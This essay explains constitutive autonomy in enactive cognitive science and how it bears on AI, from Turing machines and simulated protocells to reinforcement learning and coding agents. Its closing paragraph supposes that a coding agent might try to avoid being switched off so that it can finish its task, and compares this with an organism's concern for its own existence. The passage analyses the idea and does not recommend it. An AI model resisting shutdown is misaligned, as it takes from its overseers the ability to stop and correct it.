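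They relied on Maturana to explain self-determination. Pressing a button on a tape recorder triggers the music, but the machine's structure determines how it responds. In the same way, the symbol "0" on a tape may make one Turing machine write a "1" and another move on, because the two machines are built differently.

The last condition was precariousness. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagined a mobile Turing machine that ran on chemical energy and used its computations to find more, so that its computing and its energy supply depended on each other. They claimed only that this would give the machine some degree of precariousness, "or something close to that". They acknowledged not having shown that a computer could be precarious in the full enactive sense, which also involves purposes, norms and individuality. They added that enactivists might have other reasons for denying that minds are computers,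 such as the nature of experience.

The step about self-determination is the weakest. Maturana thought that the structure of every physical system, even a marble table, determines how it responds, so self-determination in this sense can't distinguish autonomous systems from others.

Estrada objects to the step about closure because a loop of this kind doesn't build itself. In Estrada's view, the Turing machine is "merely behaviorally and not constitutively autonomous". Rubin and colleagues warn that people often mistake recursive algorithms, like feedback loops, for organizational closure.

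On Mossio's account, closure needs constraints on at least two levels, and the loop between head and tape provides only one. To rescue the conclusion, Estrada finds a second in the machine's program, which often returns to an earlier state and so follows a closed path through its possible states. But returning to an earlier state is different from producing the thing that has the states. Estrada's own example of a closed path is water that freezes and then thaws to its original temperature, and nobody thinks that a glass of water constitutes itself by doing this.

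Casper and Artese (2020) argue in *Maintaining coherence in the situated cognition debate* that Villalobos and Dewhurst also relied on an old version of the theory. Since 2005 enactivists have required adaptivity, meaning that a system must detect when it is nearing the limits of its viability and act to move away from them. Casper and Artese see nothing adaptive in a Turing machine, and they think its tape is too simple an environment for new forms of autonomy to develop. They allow that enactivism could be combined with computation, but think nobody has yet done it convincingly. The imagined energy-seeking machine might answer part of their objection, since it could respond to a falling fuel level before the fuel ran out.

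Some researchers still side with Villalobos and Dewhurst. Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, in *Strange (mental) machines* (2025), agree that autonomy and computation are compatible, because any system with consistent responses follows regularities that an algorithm can describe. But they hold that life is "something beyond autonomous dynamics". Their view of autonomy requires less than the constitutive definition does, which makes autonomy easier to attribute to machines.

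### Precariousness

The energy-seeking machine is the most interesting part of the objection, and how we judge it depends on what precariousness adds to closure. The 2007 paper relies on Varela's 1979 definition and does not use the word "precarious". By December 2008 Froese and Di Paolo were describing constitutive autonomy as self-constitution "under precarious conditions", and they attributed this meaning to the 2007 paper. The idea was arguably there already, because processes that need one another to exist will stop if the network fails. But the later wording makes explicit a requirement that readers of the earlier paper could easily have missed.

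Enactivists wanted precariousness as an extra condition because closure alone is a formal property, which even a pattern in an abstract grid world might have. It's less clear that precariousness excludes such patterns. In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic kinds of fragility behind the concept. They illustrate all three with a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a program in which simple rules switch cells on and off. The glider is only a toy model, but their choice of it suggests that the term "precarious" needs as much care as "autonomous".

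*A Matter of Time* (2026) states the condition in terms of deadlines. Each constraint in a living system works only for a limited time, and other processes have to regenerate it before it fails. A cell membrane, for instance, can keep channeling the reactions that renew it only if they renew it soon enough. A diagram of which process depends on which does not show this timing.

If the imagined Turing machine runs out of fuel, it stops computing, but its head, tape and circuits remain, and it would carry on if somebody refuelled it a year later. A starving bacterium usually loses the machinery it would need to use new food. Bacteria that form spores are a partial exception, since they can wait for years with almost no metabolism, but a spore is made by the bacterium that formed it, whereas the Turing machine's body is made by an engineer. By the 1974 criterion, the machine's activity depends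 on its operation, but its existence as a unit still does not.

A machine that also repaired and replaced its own parts, including the parts that did the repairing, would give Villalobos and Dewhurst a much stronger example. The fact that it computed would not count against it. It would also be consistent with Varela's view, since he thought that people could make such systems.

Some researchers now treat precariousness as something to engineer. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes that an artificial agent needs a body, participation in language, and a continued existence that depends on what happens to it. It classes persistent personal agents, assistants that keep running for one user, as taking part in language but having neither a body nor precariousness. Artificial agents that regulate their own internal conditions have both but don't use language.

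Engineers can make an agent's survival depend on its behavior, most simply by writing a rule that deletes the agent when its energy reaches zero. But then the designer has decided what the agent is and what will end it, as in Beer's models of behavior, so the agent can fail to survive without having produced itself.

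## How the distinction entered enactive AI

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) used constitutive autonomy as one of two headings for sorting other people's definitions of autonomy. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) made it a condition that an artificial system must meet before its goals can count as its own. Their paper set out what AI research would look like if it took enactive cognitive science seriously.

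"Enactive artificial intelligence" cites the 2007 paper (reference 52) for the term "constitutive autonomy" and for the contrast with the behavioral autonomy that roboticists usually have in mind. The citation isn't evidence of much influence, because Froese co-wrote both papers and the journal received the first version of the second in August 2007, a month before the Lisbon conference. Most of the second paper's argument comes from Varela, the philosopher Hans Jonas and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. The 2007 paper mainly supplied names for the two kinds of autonomy and a warning that nobody yet knew how to recognize a self-constituting system outside chemistry.

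### Why a robot body was not enough

Froese and Ziemke were writing for researchers in embodied AI, who had followed Brooks in building robots that sense and act in the world. Many of them thought that giving a machine a body had solved, or at least made solvable, the old problem of meaning, which is how anything can matter to the machine itself and not just to its designer.

Froese and Ziemke disagreed. One of their examples is a robot whose controller has two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but the designer chose the labels, so calling the robot thirsty is at best a metaphor. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion. He argued that things could matter to a machine only if its makers modeled a body very much like ours, which he thought they had no chance of doing. Froese and Ziemke replied that a model is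 supposed to explain something, not duplicate it. They wanted to find the minimum conditions under which any system, however simple, has a point of view.

They found the main clue in Jonas, who had compared animals with a target-seeking torpedo. The torpedo has sensors, steering and a feedback loop between them, but it exists whether or not the loop is running. An organism has to keep going to exist. Jonas thought concern came from this need, since only a being that would cease to exist if it stopped has a stake in what happens next.

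In a footnote, Froese and Ziemke concede that this last step doesn't follow by logical necessity and doesn't explain why there is anything it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent the resulting theory is. This concession affects much of their case against robots, which repeatedly draws on Jonas.

### Goals of one's own and sense-making

Their first requirement is that a system must have constitutive autonomy to have goals of its own, or "intrinsic teleology". Someone sets a thermostat's target, but a cell has at least one standard that nobody set for it, because some events allow its self-production to continue and others end it.

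But this standard is crude. Self-constitution is all-or-nothing, so every event the cell survives is equally good, and a cell with plenty of food would be doing as well as one about to starve. An event that destroys the cell cannot be bad for it either, because the cell no longer exists.

To get finer distinctions, Froese and Ziemke turned to Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity, from 2005. Any self-producing system can tolerate some range of changes before it breaks down, and Di Paolo calls the states within that range its viability set. The set has a boundary. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, do two things when it gets close to the boundary:

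1. It distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts on the difference.
2. It turns the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or brings them closer to safe ones, so that it does not cross the boundary.

Suppose that a cell can survive any internal salt concentration between 1 and 10 units. At 9 units and rising, a merely robust cell is as alive as it was at 5, and it carries on as before until the salt kills it. An adaptive cell responds before the concentration becomes fatal, perhaps by pumping out salt or swimming away. It can tell when to respond from how hard its own regulation has to work, so it doesn't need an independent view of the outside world.

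The second requirement is that a system must be adaptive to engage in sense-making, which means evaluating what it encounters by how it affects the system's continued existence. For example, sugar is food only for something that lives on it, which must also be able to respond to a rising sugar level for the rise to have positive meaning for it. Froese and Ziemke conclude that sense-making requires both adaptivity and constitutive autonomy. They don't claim that these are enough for agency, and they expect later work to add further requirements.

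### The hard problem of enactive AI

Each requirement has a matching design principle. The first is that an artificial system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description". The second is that it must regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a viability constraint, which may come from the system or from its designer.

Froese and Ziemke call the first principle the hard problem of enactive AI, because it appears to rule out both direct design and artificial evolution, the two most popular ways of making autonomous systems. Researchers would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms by itself, and then hope that it behaves as they want. One practical benefit would be greater robustness, since a self-producing system, unlike a thermostat, also maintains its own regulating mechanism.

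The phrase "at some level of description" allows for unexpected cases. The robot EcoBot-II was powered by microbes that broke down raw biomass in onboard fuel cells. The robot didn't produce itself. But if it could ever forage well enough to keep running this way, its foraging would keep the microbes alive and the microbes would power its foraging. Froese and Ziemke suggest that this loop, rather than the robot, might then constitute itself.

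The second principle is much easier to satisfy if the designer supplies the constraint. In 2000 Di Paolo evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. Whenever a neuron left this range, its incoming connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors. The robots started avoiding the lights, which pushed their neurons out of range, and the connections began to change. Some robots eventually approached the lights again, though the sensors had never been swapped during their evolution. Their success was partly luck, because the link between approaching lights and keeping neurons in range was arbitrary. Nothing guaranteed that the neurons would return to their range only once the robot was approaching the lights.

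Simulated chemistry comes closest to satisfying the first principle. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart modeled a spherical membrane made of a component C. Particles of a substrate A seep in, and pairs of them combine on the inner surface to form B. Each C eventually decays and drifts off, leaving a hole. A B that reaches the hole becomes a new C and closes it. The sphere thus rebuilds its own boundary but does little else.

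Takashi Ikegami and Keisuke Suzuki made the membrane of the 1974 model flexible. Their simulated cell had no rule for seeking substrate, but it drifted towards higher concentrations of it because its membrane broke and mended more often on the side facing away from them.

Froese and Ziemke arranged such systems in six classes, with these examples:

| | Little interaction | Senses and acts | Also regulates how it senses and acts |
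|---|---|---|---|
| **People define the system** | Expert systems | Brooks's robots | Di Paolo's light-seeking robots |
| **The system constitutes itself** | Bourgine and Stewart's sphere | Ikegami and Suzuki's cell | No artificial example by 2009 |

A bacterium belongs in the last cell of the table. Brooks had wanted AI to begin with the intelligence of insects, and Froese and Ziemke thought even this was too ambitious. Work with real chemistry was also far from the complexity of a bacterium. Shirt-Ediss's thesis, *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), also discusses the behavioral and constitutive dimensions of autonomous agents. It concentrates on an early stage at which chemical compartments could not yet make complex components such as the lipids in their own membranes.

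### Does cognition need self-constitution?

In 2004 Bourgine and Stewart argued that self-production is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition. They proposed that a system is cognitive if and only if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a viability constraint. They imagined a robot that must keep moving about on a table without falling off. If it manages this, it is cognitive by their definition, although it doesn't produce itself. Their simulated sphere does produce itself, but they saw no meaningful way to speak of its sensations or actions, so they didn't count it as cognitive.

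Froese and Ziemke largely accept the point about sufficiency, which resembles Di Paolo's reason for introducing adaptivity, but they reject the point about necessity. If the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on the left half of the table, the robot is cognitive on the left and stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle. Nothing about the robot has changed, so the rule matters only to the experimenter.

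This argument works against the definition as it stands, because Bourgine and Stewart deliberately left "viability constraint" vague. But they could repair the definition by counting only constraints whose violation stops the system from sensing and acting. Falling off a table may smash the robot, while crossing the middle does it no harm. The ban on standing still would no longer count, but the robot that turns back at the edge would still be cognitive. To exclude that robot, Froese and Ziemke would have to say that being smashed is no loss to something that never had to keep itself in existence. This repeats Jonas's step, which they admit they can't prove.

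They also criticize Bourgine and Stewart's definition of action as any interaction that changes a system's nearby environment or its relation to that environment. A gust of wind that pushes the robot sideways changes its relation to the table, so the definition doesn't settle whether the robot or the wind acted. Di Paolo's solution is to reserve the word "behavior" for cases in which a system regulates its interactions rather than merely undergoing them. This is a good argument for requiring adaptivity but a weaker one for requiring self-constitution, since a robot that detects the edge and turns is regulating its relation to the table no matter who built it.

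*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) objects from the opposite direction. Critics of AI say that the meaning of a machine's behavior is in the observer's head, but one could say the same of any simple organism that follows rules. If first-person meaning nevertheless evolved from beings without consciousness, it might develop in artificial systems too.

Enactivists can answer part of this. A bacterium dies without food whether or not anyone is watching, so food is good for it independently of any observer. But this doesn't show that food seems good to the bacterium. To support something like that second claim, Froese and Ziemke follow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who started from our own experience of a meaningful world and of other animals as subjects. This approach is reasonable for dogs but much weaker for bacteria, where the enactive account needs it to work.

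Whether a system must constitute itself to be cognitive depends heavily on what cognition is. Bourgine and Stewart's robot shows that a system can control its behavior sensibly without constituting itself. If cognition means evaluating things for the sake of one's own continued existence, the robot is not cognitive, but mostly because Froese and Ziemke's definition already requires self-constitution.

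### Habits that keep themselves going

By 2022 Froese was exploring a way around the hard problem. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) acknowledge that agents that physically produce themselves have proved difficult to design. They take up an alternative that Di Paolo suggested in 2003 and Barandiaran and others developed. Engineers would build the robot in the usual way, but a pattern in its activity would constitute itself.

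The model is a habit, such as smoking or drinking coffee in the morning. A habit depends on processes in the brain, the muscles and the surroundings, which stay organized as they are only because the person keeps performing the habit. If the person stops for long enough, the habit dies out. This makes it precarious, much as a cell is, though in a different domain. Kiverstein and colleagues call this kind of autonomy sensorimotor autonomy. A robot with such habits would have standards of its own, because some situations would help sustain its habits and others would undermine them.

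Smoking, for example, sustains itself while damaging the smoker. If habits create standards, those standards can conflict with survival, which fits human life better than a theory that derives all concern from staying alive. But this view also gives up some of what made the cell a persuasive example. A footpath across a field persists because people walk on it, and they walk on it because it is there, but nobody thinks the footpath has a point of view. A single self-sustaining habit seems hardly a better candidate for having one. A repertoire of habits that support and compete with each other is a stronger candidate, particularly if the agent adjusts its behavior to keep the repertoire coherent. In the 2008 experiment with two simulated components, Froese and Di Paolo had already found it hard to say when such patterns form a unit.

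Kiverstein and colleagues hope to make the idea precise with the free energy principle, a mathematical framework due to the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An organism can survive only in a limited set of states, so most of the sensory states it could be in are improbable for it. The surprise of a sensory state *s* is −ln *p*(*s*), which is large when *s* is improbable. The organism can't calculate this directly, but it can keep down a related quantity, the free energy *F*, which is never smaller than the surprise:

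*F* ≥ −ln *p*(*s*)

A fish that keeps *F* low will tend to stay in water.

However, the free energy principle applies to almost anything. When two pendulums hanging from the same beam gradually fall into step, each can be described as minimizing free energy by inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore separate such cases from "adaptive active inference", in which a system selects among possible actions according to the free energy it expects to result. Other researchers object that the mathematics assumes a symmetrical relation between system and environment, whereas an agent is supposed to do the regulating. Critics also argue that the framework ignores how organisms are changed by their history, and Froese co-wrote one of the papers that Kiverstein and colleagues cite for this objection. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the two approaches may still be compatible,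 but admit that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the models that would show this.

### Who sets the reward

In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) raise similar questions about current methods. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act so as to get more reward over time. They cite Di Paolo and Jonas but neither of Froese's papers, so they probably came to the issue independently of his work.

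Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behavior, and whether the criteria for success come from the agent itself. Supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labeled, meets neither condition. A control system such as a thermostat can register how far it is from its target at each moment. A reinforcement learning agent can also learn to judge actions by their later consequences. A chess program might discover on its own that giving up its queen helped it win twenty moves later, but winning counts as success only because the programmers rewarded it. Rafiee and Sutton mention methods that reduce this dependence, such as rewarding an agent for getting better at predicting its surroundings. They still conclude that no method achieves autonomy in the enactive sense, in which the standards arise from the agent's own organization.

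Another option is to put the agent's own condition into the reward. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, proposes giving agents internal variables, such as energy or heat, with a preferred range for each. Leaving the range incurs a cost:

reward = task reward − *λ* × internal cost

Here *λ* sets how much the agent's internal condition matters relative to its task. If an overheating robot has an internal cost of 3 and *λ* is 2, it loses 6 points. Candia-Rivera suggests that such a scheme may keep success at the task from offsetting internal collapse. Subtraction alone can't ensure this, since a task worth 10 points would still leave the robot 4 points ahead. The designer also chooses the variables, the ranges and *λ*, so the proposal is a good example of adaptivity with an imposed constraint. Candia-Rivera doesn't claim that such agents would have real concerns.

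Rafiee and Sutton are harsher about large language models, which in their view effectively learn by imitating patterns in human data and can't evaluate their own output without external signals. This is a fair description of training a model to predict the next word, but it leaves out much of how current systems work. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, and agents built on them check their work as they go. A coding agent, for example, runs its program, reads the error message and tries again. The error message comes from outside the model, but so does the reward in reinforcement learning, so for self-evaluation such agents should be grouped with reinforcement learning rather than supervised learning. Rafiee and Sutton's argument about the criteria is stronger, because developers choose the rewards and users choose the tasks.

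### The question of 2007, asked of a coding agent

Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo asked whether the agents of their day were more autonomous than those of 1991. We can ask the same about the coding agents that developers use in 2026, but the answer here applies the paper's distinction to a kind of system it does not cover.

The behavior of artificial agents has advanced enormously since Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans. Herbert could pursue only the one purpose its builders gave it. When a developer describes a fault in a program, a coding agent finds the relevant files, works out a likely cause, changes the code and tests the result. It may work for hours without help, setting itself smaller goals. However, Herbert had to cope with a physical office, while a coding agent works among files and tools that people have already arranged for computers.

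There has been no comparable progress in self-constitution, since the agent does nothing to produce or preserve the language model it runs on. When it finishes or crashes, the developer can start another copy. Some agents save notes that guide their later behavior, which in turn leads them to revise the notes. This is a little like a habit, except that the notes persist even when unused. Helping to train a successor would not count as self-constitution either, because the agent would be producing another system rather than itself.

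A coding agent might also try to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing a task. This could look like the concern Jonas found in organisms, but the agent would be preserving itself for a task somebody gave it, whereas Jonas's organism has to be active to go on existing.
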